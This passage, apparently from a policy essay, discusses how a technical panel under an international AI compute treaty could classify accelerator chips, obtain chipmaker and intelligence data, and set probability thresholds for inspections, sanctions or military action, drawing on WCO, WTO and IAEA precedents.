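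One remedy would be to let the panel's finding on whether an item matches the list entry stand unless every council member agreed to reject it, much as the World Trade Organization treats reports by its dispute panels. If a state withheld samples, the panel could assume the dimensions least favorable to that state that are consistent with the maker's published data. It should make this assumption only when judging the match, because a state may refuse to hand over chips to protect a trade secret, and its refusal is weak evidence of how the chips are used.

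No voting rule can force a major power to accept a finding, but states do sometimes follow technical rulings that do not legally bind them. In the WCO's *Survey on the Non-Application of HSC Classification Decisions* (2000), 27 of 34 respondents said that, to their knowledge, they had applied all of the committee's decisions over the previous five years, although the decisions bound the national courts of only six respondents. These answers were self-reported, and the stakes were import duties. A government that thought its security depended on a cluster would be much less likely to comply.

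States may also bypass a body if its rulings settle too little. Most classification disputes at the World Trade Organization went ahead without a decision from the customs committee, according to *Why are Customs Classification Issues Adjudicated at the WTO?*, an article in the Global Trade and Customs Journal. This is a reason to give a panel finding that an item matches a list entry some automatic effect, such as a duty to add the item to the declaration.

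Chipmakers will resist giving their designs to competitors' governments, but they share information when a classification affects their sales. The International Chamber of Commerce has arranged demonstrations of drones, smartphones and multicomponent circuits for customs officials. A company has less reason to cooperate when a ruling might restrict its product.

For the accelerators, the panel would need the area of each die, the type of transistor and enough of the layout to see what the storage dies do, rather than the full design. Specialists could read the drawings at the maker's offices without taking copies. Scher and colleagues have a similar rule that inspectors may not remove data or storage devices from training sites. If the maker still refused, laboratories could measure the chips instead, but this would cost more and leave more doubt about the storage dies.

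Intelligence services will be even more reluctant to reveal their sources. The IAEA repeatedly asked governments for information it could act on in Iraq, and received more toward the end of the inspections, but the amount remained limited. A panel does not need to know the source if the service supplies something to check. State B could name a building to visit, or the dates on which a training run should appear in the power records, without explaining how it knew.

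An allegation that nobody can check should at most open an inquiry. Governments gave the IAEA the papers on Iraq's supposed uranium deal with Niger, which allowed it to show that they were forged. With only a summary, it would have had much more trouble detecting the fraud.

Technical panels also make mistakes, as NGIC's specialists did when they failed to look up the rocket. The requirement to include the ordinary product addresses that error more directly than a more diverse panel would. The UN rules required experts from "the broadest possible geographical base," which might help, but people from many countries can share the same wrong assumption. A single reconsideration based on new technical information, as the UN allowed, would also address the error more directly, whereas unlimited appeals would let a state reopen the case whenever it disliked the answer.

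A neutral panel may also be hard to set up. The WCO considered creating one in the late 1990s to settle its disputes faster. In *Policy Issues Relating to the Harmonized System* (1999), the WCO secretariat admitted that the discussion had been "quite unfocused" and that no one had clearly defined the idea.

### False accusations and missed items

Even a good panel will leave some doubt, and the council has to act or wait. Suppose that M is the harm from a real violation that the council could have prevented, and F is the harm from acting against a state that has done nothing wrong. If p is the probability of a violation, acting is the better choice when

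p × M > (1 − p) × F, or p > F / (F + M).

The required probability depends heavily on what the council plans to do. The table sets M at 100, uses invented values for F, and generously assumes that each measure would prevent all the harm.

| Measure | Harm if the state is innocent (F) | Probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for an explanation | 1 | 1% |
| Inspect at short notice | 5 | 5% |
| Impose sanctions | 50 | 33% |
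| Attack the site | 400 | 80% |

On these numbers, an analyst who saw an 8 percent chance that the tubes were for centrifuges, as in the earlier example, could have supported inspections but not sanctions or an attack. In 2002, US officials used a disputed finding about the tubes to argue for war, which required far stronger evidence than an inspection did.

False accusations can also outnumber correct ones when violations are rare. Imagine 100 disputed clusters, of which five are secretly training a banned model. If a panel accuses 90 percent of the violators and 10 percent of the innocent holders, it will make an average of 4.5 correct accusations and 9.5 false ones. Wrongly accused states might stop cooperating, which would make later violations harder to find. The panel could reduce this damage by treating a suspicion as grounds for an inspection and accusing a state only if the inspection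 confirms a violation.

The choice of M is the most contentious part. Scher and colleagues believe that superintelligence could kill everyone, and Article XII of their draft would allow military action as a last resort. Someone who shared their view might raise M from 100 to 10,000. The probability needed for an attack would then fall from 80 percent to about 4 percent, unless F rose too. F might well rise, because attacking a nuclear-armed state over a mistaken reading of a die's area could itself cause a catastrophe.

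Two governments could therefore agree on every measurement of State A's accelerators and still disagree about whether to attack the data center. Specialists can narrow the range for p by examining chips and records, but they have no special authority over M and F. If they let their view of the danger affect whether they count a die as logic, the council would weigh that danger twice, in the classification and again in the response.
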